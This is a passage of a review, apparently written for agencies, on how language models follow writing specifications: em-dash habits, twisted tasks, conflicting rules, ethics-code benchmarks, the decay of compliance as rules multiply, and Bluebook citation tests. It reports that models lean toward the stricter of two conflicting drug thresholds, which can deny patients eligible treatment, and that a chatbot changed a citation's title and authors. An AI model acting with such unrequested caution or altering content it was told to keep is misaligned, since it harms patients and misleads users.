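*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested a narrower habit. Twelve models wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first freely and then with an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. The instruction eliminated markdown from eleven models' essays. Claude Haiku 3.5 still used some, but its rate fell from 5.4 formatting features per 1,000 words to 0.9. Reward models often favor bold text and lists, as the last section described, but in these essays one sentence in the prompt removed all or most of that formatting.

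Em dashes, which the instruction did not mention, varied much more. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10.6 per 1,000 words to 9.1, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Two Llama models used none in either condition. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range.

Freeburg then repeated the test on four models and added a third condition, which kept the markdown ban and told the model not to use em dashes:

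| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes banned too | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 broke a plain, one-line ban about four times per 1,000 words, and about seven times per 1,000 in essays with a target of 5,000 words. The newer GPT-5.4 did not have this problem, so the problem is not permanent in language models.

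Freeburg attributes models' use of em dashes to markdown habits carried over into prose. Training text is full of markdown, which uses dashes to mark boundaries, and models learn to organize text around those boundaries. When an instruction rules out headers and bullets, models still use the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Preference training then strengthens or weakens the tendency.

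Some of the evidence fits. Across the twelve models, those that used more markdown tended to use more em dashes (a correlation of about 0.57 in Freeburg's figures). Instructions that banned markdown without mentioning em dashes also reduced em dashes in several models.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. If models keep em dashes under a markdown ban because em dashes pass for prose, Claude Opus 4.6 should have kept them too, but the ban removed nearly all of them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used plenty of markdown but only four em dashes in 8,186 words, about a seventh of the human rate, so it shows little sign of a special tendency that preference training could amplify. A simpler explanation for GPT-4.1 keeping its em dashes in the second condition is that its instructions didn't prohibit them.

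Freeburg discusses two rival explanations, that the habit comes from nineteenth-century books in the training text and that raters like prose that sounds educated. Neither is ruled out. Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to test, because it can explain a high rate as amplification and a low rate as suppression. The experiment does support the claim that models trained on broadly similar text differ enormously in this habit and in how easily instructions reduce it, so the later stages of training probably matter most.

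### Doing the usual task instead

A habit can also concern the task itself. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave small Qwen3.5 models familiar exercises with a twist: choose a wrong option, report the opposite of a review's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. Thinking was switched off. Their measure, the instruction-following failure rate, covers only the items a model gets right under normal instructions:

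failure rate = P(usual answer under the twisted instruction | correct answer under the normal one)

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, then still gives the correct answer to 72 of those 90 when asked for a wrong one. Its failure rate is 72/90, or 80%. The rate excludes the other ten questions because a model that can't answer a question correctly might pick a wrong option by accident and appear to follow the instruction.

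On a school reading test, the failure rate fell as model size increased, from 95.7% at 0.8 billion parameters to 80.7% at 4 billion, 25.1% at 9 billion and 4.2% at 27 billion. The smallest model got 70% of the questions right under normal instructions, so it could do the exercise but could rarely follow an instruction to do something else with it.

Larger models did not always do better. On one set of sums, the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion. Wording mattered most for mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings of the same request, so it must have obeyed some phrasings almost always and others almost never.

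This matters to an agency that runs a small model on its own computers to keep case files private. Filling in a record from notes without adding an assessment looks almost the same as summarizing the notes, but it is a less familiar task. The study covers one model family and no professional documents, but it gives a good reason to test several phrasings of a rule before relying on one.

### When two written rules disagree

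A template's guidance note sometimes contradicts the sample record attached to it, and the model's habits then help decide which one it follows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, measured this by putting two incompatible rules in one prompt and asking a question whose answer depends on which rule the model follows. They swapped the order of the rules and which rule appeared in which format, so that neither order nor format could explain the result.

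In 550 mathematical conflicts, models followed a rule written as a formula rather than one in plain words 87% of the time. They followed a rule in plain words rather than a set of worked examples 78% of the time.

The study also used 166 conflicts built from US drug labels. Each paired a real threshold, for kidney function or for a child's minimum age, with an altered one. All nine models followed written rules more often than examples, which they followed in at most 38.5% of cases. The models also leaned toward the stricter threshold, choosing it 52% to 87% of the time. They picked the real threshold 51% to 57% of the time, close to chance. Models with a clear lean picked the real threshold 70% to 91% of the time when it was the stricter one and 17% to 43% of the time when it was the looser one.

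In medicine, a lean toward caution can do harm, such as denying a drug to a child who is old enough to have it. If an agency leaves last year's policy in the prompt beside this year's, the model could follow whichever is stricter. The prompts in this experiment did not indicate which rule had authority, and adding a line identifying it might well change the outcome.

When examples conflict with written instructions, models sometimes follow the examples. In 67 programming conflicts between written documentation and visible tests, Gemma-3-4B followed the tests 16.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 followed them 97.1% of the time. Models also rarely object to a contradiction. When Wang and colleagues let two models answer "uncertain", one did so in about 6% of trials and the other in 17%.

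### Duties that nobody mentions

Unlike these tests, *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rule out of the prompt. It draws on fifteen Russian codes of professional ethics, for notaries, auditors, nurses and others, and contains 3,433 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaching a particular clause. Each is paired with a legitimate request set in the same situation. Because the model sees only the request, the test measures how far the model's trained habits happen to agree with a profession's rules.

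The researchers tested fourteen models (counting two snapshots of one model separately) on 279 of the requests, and eleven breached the code more than 60% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, avoiding a breach in 84.9% of cases while refusing only 7 of the 279 legitimate twins. Warnings were a poor guide to compliance. Of the 551 answers that gave a warning but did not refuse, 400 still breached the clause.

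The eleven weaker models avoided a breach in 28.7% of cases when the clause was a prohibition, but in only 14.3% when it was a positive duty. The three strongest did about equally well on both, at 73.1% and 70.5%. Anichkov and colleagues suggest that breaching a positive duty usually means leaving something out, such as the itemized charges in a client's statement, which looks like ordinary editing. All fourteen models did better on confidentiality than on other duties, presumably because general safety training covers privacy.

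The difference in compliance between prohibitions and duties may shrink once the rule is in the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that coding agents failed to follow 23.8% of stated rules that required something and 20.8% of those that forbade or capped something. Coding is very different from notarial work, so this is only weak evidence for stating a duty in the prompt rather than relying on the model's training to cover it.

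Turning on reasoning here lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63.8% to 42.0% and Qwen3.6-27B's from 71.4% to 52.9%, and both models refused about half as often. One explanation consistent with both these drops and the gains from reasoning in *Inverse IFEval* is that reasoning makes a model more likely to carry out the request in front of it. This helps when the request is an odd rule about typos, but does harm when the model should stop, as with a breach of professional duty or a question with no correct option.

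### What a real template adds

For the visit record, this evidence is encouraging about rule 5, which bans bullets and bold. Both are visible features, and most current models can obey a ban on them. It is less certain that models will follow rule 8, because their usual task is to fill a field in, so the agency should test that rule on notes with real gaps.

These experiments measured layout, punctuation, choice of answer and willingness to refuse. None tested whether a model keeps a speaker's pronouns and contractions, stays in the past tense or avoids nominalizations when told to. Rule 6, which calls for the person's own words, depends on these choices of wording. They distinguish a witness statement from a chat reply and, unlike bullet points, can come up in every sentence.

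The tests were also easier in some respects than following a template. Most had one to three rules and required a short answer, and those with more rules were programming tasks. Gao and colleagues did not check whether the content got worse when the format improved, and Freeburg counted marks on the page without judging the essays. A record can follow rule 5 perfectly and still leave out the four unopened letters. A better test would give models real case notes and a council's full template, switch off one rule at a time, and compare the grammar and facts in the drafts.

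## Stating the rules in the prompt: number, order and wording

The simplest way to get a model to follow a specification is to paste it into the prompt. The visit record has only eight rules, but a real template with its guidance notes can easily have 30, and a legal citation manual has hundreds. Most of the experiments on trained habits used three rules or fewer, so they don't show how compliance changes as the list grows.

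### What the general benchmarks check

An instruction-following benchmark gives a model a task and some rules, then counts the rules that the answer satisfies. IFEval (2023) made it standard to check every rule with a short program. Its 541 prompts each have one to three rules, drawn from 25 types such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. Frontier models now score close to 100% on it. IFBench (2025) adds 58 types that a program can also check, partly to test whether models have learned to follow rules in general or only the types in IFEval.

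A program can't check tone or whether a text suits its audience, so AdvancedIF (2025) uses a model to check responses against yes-or-no criteria that experts wrote for each of its 1,645 prompts. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-5 satisfied every criterion on about 78% of the prompts.

Two benchmarks from 2026 use both kinds of check. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads the rules over the turns of a conversation and scores the final reply. One part uses format rules from IFBench that a program checks, and the other uses criteria that mostly need a judge. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), the model writes whole documents, and in most tasks each rule applies to one section.

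| Benchmark | Rules per task | Who checks | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1 to 3 | Program | Close to 100% |
| AdvancedIF | 6 to 10 on average | Judge | GPT-5: every criterion met on 78% of prompts |
| ComplexIF, format rules | 1 to 3 | Program | Gemini 3.1 Pro: every rule met on 48.4% of tasks |
| ComplexIF, other criteria | 1 to 20 | Mostly a judge | Claude Opus 4.6: every criterion met on 76.5% of tasks |
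| LIFT, section rules | Up to 80 | Both | GPT-5.5: 0.96 of the available marks |
| LIFT, whole-document rules | Far fewer | Both | Kimi K3: 0.84 of the available marks |

The 14 models tested in ComplexIF satisfied only 37.5% of its individual format rules on average, but these rules are deliberately awkward. One type, for example, requires a keyword at an exact word position. The same models satisfied 90.6% of the criteria in the other part of ComplexIF, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. Fixed headings and DD/MM/YYYY dates are probably easier than most of the format rules, so neither figure predicts how well models would do on the visit record.

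The choice of checker also changes the scores. When Xu and colleagues had three judge models grade the same replies, a tested model's score varied by 7.1 points on average, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Kutomanov finds a larger gap in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which tested up to ten format rules at once. With ten rules, a model judge passed 65.7% of answers as fully compliant, while a program passed 21.3%.

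### The arithmetic of joint compliance

Suppose a specification has 30 rules and a model follows each of them 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 30 hold is

0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.55

So a model that almost never breaks any particular rule still produces a defective document nearly half the time. The same calculation for other rates gives:

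| Per-rule compliance | All 8 rules hold | All 30 rules hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 4% |
| 95% | 66% | 21% |
| 98% | 85% | 55% |
| 99% | 92% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

To get 95% of 30-rule documents fully right, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.8% of the time.

As with the 100 visit records, the result depends on whether the breaches fall in the same documents. If each of 30 rules is followed in 98% of documents, the share of documents that follow all 30 could be anywhere from 40%, if no document breaks more than one rule, to 98%, if the same 2% of documents break every rule.

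Rules also differ in difficulty, so the expected share of documents that follow all of them is the product of their separate compliance rates. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas when that was the only rule, but it produced a set number of paragraphs 87% of the time, a set number of sentences 73% and an exact number of characters 62%. The share of fully compliant documents can't exceed the rate for the hardest rule. With 30 rules that are each followed 98% of the time, the expected share is 55%, and replacing one of them with a rule followed 62% of the time lowers it to about 35%. A rule that contradicts a trained habit, like those in *Inverse IFEval*, can have the same effect.

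### How real decay departs from the arithmetic

The calculation also assumes that a model follows a rule as reliably alongside other rules as on its own. Kutomanov gives GPT-4o's figures from *When Instructions Multiply*. With one rule, the model complied 94% of the time. At that rate, it would follow all ten of ten rules in 54% of answers, but it did so in only 21%. Per-rule compliance had fallen to 85% with ten rules, and 0.85<sup>10</sup> is about 20%. Multiplying therefore works well enough if the per-rule rate is measured with all the rules present.

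Newer models show the same decline. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt included the same five rules, among them a word-count range, a number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied all ten rules in 93.8% of essays, all 20 in 75.0% and all 40 in 23.8%. If its per-rule success rate had stayed the same as with ten rules, it would have satisfied all 40 in about 77% of essays (0.938<sup>4</sup>). It fell short of that even though the added rules were mostly easier than the original five. With 80 rules, no model satisfied all of them in more than 2% of essays.

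The most detailed study of this decline is Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Vasileva gave 15 models between one and 12 rules at a time, from a pool of 36 types, and had programs check all of them. Averaged over the models, per-rule compliance with *k* rules closely followed

72.0% × 0.922<sup>k−1</sup>

so each extra rule left the rate at 92.2% of what it had been. That is a gentle decline, but whole-document compliance collapses, because the falling rate also gets multiplied by itself more times. Even GPT-5.5, the best model, satisfied every rule less than half the time once there were seven. For 12 of the 15 models, that point came at three rules or fewer.

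A smooth decline in each rule's compliance rate, multiplied over many rules, is enough to produce this steep drop. Vasileva describes the drop as a phase transition, the physics term for a sudden change of state such as freezing, but the figures can be explained without one.

With eight rules, compliance averaged about 41% per rule and 5.7% for whole documents. If each rule had a 41% chance of being followed, independently of the others, fewer than one answer in a thousand would follow all eight. The real figure is much higher mainly because the average mixes strong models with weak ones, and easy sets of rules with hard ones. An agency should therefore estimate whole-document compliance using figures for its own model and rules.

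Vasileva found that, for individual models, failing one rule was nearly independent of failing another. The average pair of rules scored 0.067 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always fail together. The pairs with much higher scores depended on the same feature of the text, so one wrong sentence count broke every rule that relied on it. Similarly, if the model leaves the heading "Views of the person" out of the visit record, it breaks rule 1 and probably rule 6.

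Some rules held up far better in company than others. These are success rates for a rule on its own and averaged over all of Vasileva's tests:

| Rule | Alone | Average over 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Use a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

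Vasileva argues that models must track the fragile rules throughout the answer, while the robust ones require only a single decision. If so, as a template grows, models should still reliably choose a risk level from a closed list but become worse at keeping to a 600-word limit. Testing one rule at a time would miss this difference, because models followed each of these five rules almost perfectly when it was given alone.

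In ComplexIF, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found that per-rule compliance with the format rules stayed between 33.4% and 40.1% as the number of those rules rose from one to three, while the share of tasks with every rule satisfied fell from 33.4% to 12.5%. Three rules may be too few to show a decline in per-rule compliance. The task selection could also hide a decline. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model satisfied all its rules in at least one of eight attempts, which removes the combinations hardest to satisfy together.

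### Does more thinking or another attempt help?

In ComplexIF, letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised the share of tasks in which it satisfied every format rule from 22.3% to 37.6%, but its replies were about eight times as long. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family to the 27-billion-parameter one raised that share by only about seven percentage points.

Vasileva, however, found that telling a model to plan first made no difference when the output budget was the same with and without the plan. Vasileva attributes any benefit to the budget, which would reconcile the two results. On this account, a model benefits from having enough room in the output to work through its answer, and adding "plan your answer first" to the prompt does little if it already has that room.

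Asking a model to check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules it could handle by one or two at most. If the five attempts had been independent, the gain in whole-document compliance would have peaked at over 50 points, but it peaked at 22 to 24. The models evidently tended to fail on the same prompts repeatedly, so an agency that plans to generate several drafts and keep a compliant one should expect a smaller gain than independent drafts would give.

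### How many rules can a model hold?

In the best-known attempt to find a limit, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* reports in its abstract that even the best model included only 68% of the words when given 500. According to Kutomanov's summary, reasoning models such as o3 were almost flawless up to a point and then declined quickly, GPT-4.1 declined at a constant rate, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

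Those figures are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from May 2026 in which new models included all 500 words. With 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included 99%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, but the improvement is credible because Arize also reran three of the original models and got curves close to the published ones.

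The test doesn't support the company's conclusion that prompts can now contain thousands of detailed instructions when those instructions are binding conventions. Including a word is about the easiest kind of rule to follow, because the model can put the word anywhere and needs to use it only once. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks about 50, which would count as total failure if each were compulsory. Eliav's models scored zero by 80 rules partly because Eliav gave credit only for perfect essays, and partly because the required words had to fit within a fixed length alongside bans and counts.

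Kutomanov tried to isolate the effect of the number of rules with a test in which the text is a meaningless string of nouns and each rule replaces one noun with another, such as "lake" with "stone". No rule interferes with any other, and a program can determine the right word at every position. Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level, such as one half.

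The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct replacement, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 2.9 when it is 95%. Under the lightest load, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, started at 18.8. Each added rule lowers this value, because it makes the list longer and because rules further down the list are harder to apply. The capacity is the number of rules at which the value falls to the level for a chosen success rate. For 50%, this was about 44 to 46 rules, with a margin of error of nearly seven. For 95%, after an allowance for some texts being harder than others, it was 37 or 38, so about eight extra rules lowered the model's success rate from 95% to 50%.

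Capacity also depended on how much of the text the rules affected. With eight rules and a text with only eight different words, so that every word needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. When every word needed replacing, its capacity at 95% fell to 18 or 19 rules.

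The number 44 comes from one old model and an artificial task, so it is a poor basis for planning a template. The finding about density is more useful. Rule 7, which separates observation from opinion, can apply to every sentence of a visit record, while rule 3 applies to one field. Counting each as one rule probably understates how much a model must do to follow rule 7.

### Rules that apply to one section

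Most rules in a professional template concern only part of the document. LIFT, the benchmark closest to this situation, gives the model a topic, an outline of headings and a list of rules for each section, such as what the section must cover, which language to use and how often a word must appear. The program or judge then checks each rule only against the text of its section.

Goldstein and colleagues used this design to separate two kinds of crowding. They kept the number of rules in one section fixed and added rules elsewhere in the document. Each step up in the density of those other rules changed the section's score by this much on average:

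| Model | Change per step |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5% |

A long template, then, isn't much of a problem for a frontier model as long as each section has only a few rules of its own. Thirty rules spread over ten headings are likely to be easier to follow than thirty that apply everywhere. For a small model, rules in distant sections still make it harder to follow the ones that apply.

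Some models had more trouble with rules that applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on tasks with section rules and 0.71 on tasks where every rule applied to the entire text, even though those tasks had far fewer rules. Claude Fable 5 fell from 0.88 to 0.65, but GPT-5 nano did better on whole-document rules. One likely reason for the drops is that a model has more places to break a rule that covers the whole text. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of this effect.

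The visit record has some rules for single sections and some for the whole document. The closed list of risk levels belongs under "Assessment and risk level", and the rule about the person's own words belongs under "Views of the person", so it makes sense to write them there in the prompt rather than in a list at the top. The 600-word limit and the order of the headings apply to the whole record and can't be moved under one heading, so those are the rules to watch. Goldstein and colleagues compared rules for a section with rules for a whole document, but they didn't test two ways of writing the same rule. Moving rules under their headings is therefore a reasonable inference that an agency should try out first.

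A score of 0.96 is a kind of per-rule compliance, so even at that level, thirty independent rules would all hold in about 29% of documents. The judge model in LIFT was also fallible, scoring 0.73 out of 1 for agreement with human markers.

A more drastic approach is to have the model write each section in a separate request that contains only that section's rules. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tested models on instructions averaging 1,723 words and about 12 rules, recommends splitting tasks this way because models rarely followed very long instructions perfectly. Given the results from LIFT, splitting should help small models most. However, a model writing one section at a time can't keep the whole record under 600 words unless each section has its own limit.

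### Does the order of the rules matter?

Studies disagree on whether a rule's position in the list affects how well models follow it. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven older models up to 20 rules for business texts such as memos and marketing emails. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often followed those near the end. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini did worst on the last rules, and reports that the models tested by Jaroslawicz and colleagues missed words late in the list more often, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect.

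Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the lists. Vasileva never used more than 12 rules. In Kutomanov's data, compliance barely fell over the first eight positions and dropped mainly much further down, so a short list would hardly show the drop.

Another part comes from real differences between models. Kutomanov's review describes an earlier experiment in which, on the same task, GPT-4 favored early words and Llama 3 8B favored late ones.

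Purpura and colleagues' averaging method overstates compliance with early rules relative to late ones. They averaged compliance at each position over every prompt long enough to have it, so the first position includes prompts with one rule and prompts with 20, while the 20th includes only prompts with 20, where every rule is harder to follow. This could account for some of the higher compliance with early rules in Llama and Qwen3, but it can't explain why Claude and Gemini followed late rules more often. Kutomanov's statistical model avoids the problem by estimating the effects of list length and position separately.

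For a template with a dozen rules, order is probably the lowest priority. With a much longer list, an agency could run the same test notes with the rules in several random orders and see whether the same rules keep failing. If a rule fails wherever it appears, moving it won't help. Two techniques from older results in Kutomanov's review are also worth trying. In one result, models did best with the hardest rules first. In the other, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

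### Layout and placement

Eliav presented the same rules as Markdown, plain text, flowing prose and a table, and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text. For most models the difference was a point or two and changed direction as the number of rules grew. Qwen 35B scored higher with plain text, by 4.8 points at 160 rules.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception. With 40 rules written as prose, its per-rule compliance was 18.1 points lower than with plain text. Many of the failed answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model checking the rules. An average over the five models would have hidden this drop.

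Placement mattered slightly more than layout, but again in no consistent direction. At 160 rules, putting the rules in the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7, and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5's. The number of rules had a much larger effect, and no layout or placement made up for it in any model at 80 rules. An agency is therefore better off choosing a layout that staff can read and maintain, then checking that the layout doesn't reduce its own model's compliance.

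### Wording, and rules that pull against each other

Small changes in wording can matter more than layout. Kutomanov's review describes a version of IFEval in which a model got credit only if it also followed several close variants of each instruction. Scores fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the steadiest model, and by 61.8% for the least steady. An editor who makes even small wording changes to the guidance notes should therefore run the tests again.

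Some rules are hard to follow because they conflict with other rules. Purpura and colleagues found that most of the models they tested struggled to reach a set readability level while using a list of required keywords. Public bodies create this conflict whenever they ask for plain English and require statutory terms. Rewording either rule won't remove the conflict. The specification has to rank the two rules or exempt the statutory terms from the readability score.

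When two rules conflict, a model has to break one, and it may break the one a lawyer would keep. Vasileva included 444 impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". All 15 models had the same consistent preferences, including for a required word over a banned letter and for natural prose over an imposed pattern of sentence lengths. These preferences don't reflect which rule has legal force.

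Formatting rules can also harm the content. In one experiment that Kutomanov cites, adding a format requirement cut a model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 93% to 27%. That case is extreme, but it is a reason to recheck a draft's facts after adding a layout rule.

### Showing the convention instead of stating it

Many agencies attach a completed record to their template and expect staff to copy its style. An example can convey things that are hard to put into a rule, such as how much detail an observation needs, but it doesn't mark which features are binding. If the sample has three sentences under "Observations" and a risk level of Medium, a model can't infer from the sample alone that the heading is compulsory while the number of sentences and the Medium rating are specific to that record.

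The evidence favors using examples alongside written rules. When Wang and colleagues made written rules and examples conflict in drug-label tests, models mostly followed the rules. Nieth and colleagues added human samples to the prompt, which mostly brought small gains in style. Neither study tested a template with a matching sample, the combination an agency would normally supply.

The choice of sample probably matters too. Agencies tend to pick a record with every field complete, which shows the headings and dates but not what to write when the notes lack information. A better sample for the visit record would have "No information recorded" under the risk level, because the rule for missing information is the one a model is most likely to break, by adding something the notes don't contain.

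## Legal documents: citations, pleadings and court forms

American lawyers cite their sources according to *The Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages that sets a citation form for almost every kind of document. Few of the experiments described so far used more than a few dozen kinds of rule, so *The Bluebook* is a much bigger test of whether a model can follow a specification.

Some of the Bluebook's rules cover tiny details. For example, when "e.g." follows another introductory word such as "See", the comma before it is italic and the comma after it is not. Courts sometimes penalize bad citations. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) quotes a federal court in Ohio that could not find a case because the defendants had left out its full date. The court admonished the lawyers and warned that it would disregard case citations that did not point to the exact page.

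### One citation, part by part

The table breaks a citation of *Dunbar v. State*, a Florida case, into its parts. The percentages come from a test in which Dahl and Martínez gave six models many citations, each with one part missing, and asked them to fill it in. Each percentage is an average for that kind of part, not a result for this case.

| Part | Meaning | Correct | Correct, ignoring typeface |
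|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar v. State | The parties, shortened by set rules | 45% | 72% |
| 46 So. 3d 81 | Volume 46 of the *Southern Reporter*, third series, page 81 | 58% | 88% |
| (Fla. Dist. Ct. App. 2010) | The court and year | 58% | 83% |
| rev'd on other grounds, 89 So. 3d 901 (Fla. 2012) | A higher court reversed the decision, but for a reason unrelated to the point cited; its opinion is at this place | 40% | 55% |

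Many of the rules depend on one another. The last bracket has to name Florida because the *Southern Reporter* prints decisions from several states. If the later decision had come from the US Supreme Court and appeared in that court's own reports, the citation would not name a court.

A writer can also put a signal such as "See" before the citation to show how the source supports the sentence. The models chose the right signal 36% of the time, though lawyers sometimes disagree about which signal is right.

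One model shortened "rev'd on other grounds" to "rev'd". A reader would assume that the higher court had rejected the point the lawyer was relying on.

### How often models get a whole citation right

The main test had 914 requests for a complete citation, each with all the facts the model needed. Some came from exercises in two legal-writing textbooks and used the manual's rules for court documents. The rest came from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review* and used its rules for academic articles. A citation counted as correct only if it matched the answer exactly, including italics and small capitals, which the models could mark with simple tags. Dahl and Martínez forgave stray spaces and final periods. These are the results without extended reasoning, in percent:

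| Model | Court documents | Law reviews | Combined | Combined, ignoring typeface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.5 | 42.1 | 51.3 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.6 | 34.8 | 49 | 63 |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.9 | 30.0 | 46 | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.2 | 24.0 | 44 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 18.1 | 42.2 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.5 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 44 |

The combined average was 42.6%, but the column for court documents is more relevant to a law firm. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first in that column, compared with fifth overall, and five of the six models are within six points of each other. The column is still only a rough guide to performance on a real brief, because Dahl and Martínez weighted the kinds of source by how often they appear in the *Harvard Law Review*, where 57% of citations are to books, articles and other sources outside case law and legislation. Briefs presumably cite more cases,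 which the models generally handled better.

The models did worst on citation forms with unusual conditions. They got 71.5% of short repeat citations to a case right and 52.7% of basic case citations, but only 18.1% of citations to court filings. They got 6.6% right for statutes in electronic databases, where the citation has to state how up to date the database is.

Most of the wrong citations would still lead a reader to the source, but a few would not. In one, a model invented a place of publication for an unpublished Mississippi case. In another, a model left out the author of an article. A similar error occurred in a real case in April 2025, when a lawyer at Latham & Watkins gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source and asked it to format the citation. The chatbot returned a wrong title and wrong authors, and the lawyer filed them with the court. As with Ada Okafor's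 words in the visit record, the chatbot was asked to change only the form but also changed the content.

Dahl and Martínez also entered OpenAI's reasoning models in the exams that five law reviews use to choose student editors, using o3 for four exams and GPT-5 for the other. The model came 131st of 291 candidates at one school, 133rd of 157 at another, last of 119 at a third and 44th of 85 at a fourth. At the fifth, it scored below all the successful candidates. It would not have won a regular place at any of them. According to the paper's abstract, the model performed far below the average candidate, which is hard to reconcile with its rankings at two of the schools, where it placed in the middle or a little above. But many of the exams also gave marks for proofreading, which the model did well, so the rankings probably overstate how well it handled citations.

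### What changes when the model has the manual

To test whether the models made errors because they did not know the rules, Dahl and Martínez gave GPT-5.6 Sol the relevant parts of the manual with each request. They selected the rules and examples themselves, so the model did not have to search for them, but it still had to read between 17,000 and 67,000 tokens. The share of correct citations rose from 42.2% to 63.1%. Letting the model reason first, without the rules, had raised it only to 47.5%.

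Dahl and Martínez call the 21-point gain from the rules modest, which seems harsh. With the rules, accuracy in court-document form rose from 56.8% to 97.3% on printed federal statutes and from 45% to 85% on court filings, but fell from 15% to 10% on electronic statutes. Some of these groups are small (the whole test had only 38 electronic statutes), so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that many failures happened because the model didn't know the rules, and that it misapplied other rules even when given the text.

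The gain was larger for law-review citations, from 18.1% to 47.1%. Much of it came from better use of typefaces, probably because the model could copy the formatted examples in the manual. This gives some support for attaching a well-chosen sample to a template along with the written rules.

### Letting a program apply the rules

The most successful method took the formatting away from the model:

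1. The model reads the request and picks the type of source from a list of 47.
2. It receives a schema for that type, with a few examples, and fills in the fields. For *Kelo v. City of New London*, these include the parties' full names, the volume (545), the page (469), the full title of the reports, the court and the year.
3. An ordinary program shortens the names, looks up the abbreviations and sets the typeface, which gives *Kelo v. City of New London*, 545 U.S. 469 (2005).

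Given the right fields, the program formatted every citation in the benchmark correctly. It also got 98.2% of 228 new citations right, which is stronger evidence because Dahl and Martínez checked and corrected the benchmark's answers while building the program.

With the program, the six models' average rose from 42.6% to 75.0%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model without the program, reached 77.0% with it, well above any model's score without it. Kimi K3 improved overall but fell from 63.2% to 60.4% on court documents. Dahl and Martínez attribute much of its weaker performance to its provider, which did not check that the model's answers fitted the schema.

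The program cannot correct a wrong field. If the model records the reversal of *Dunbar* but leaves out "on other grounds", the program will produce a neat citation that misleads the reader. This is probably one reason the method helped relatively little with cases that need a later history or an explanatory note, where average accuracy rose from 29.5% to 39.0%.

The next table compares the methods for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column gives the probability that all ten citations in a ten-citation brief comply, assuming errors are independent.

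| Method | Court documents | Law reviews | All ten citations in a brief correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.3% | 18.1% | 2% |
| With reasoning | 69.7% | 25.3% | 3% |
| With the rules in the prompt | 79.2% | 47.1% | 10% |
| With the formatting program | 84.0% | 73.8% | 17% |

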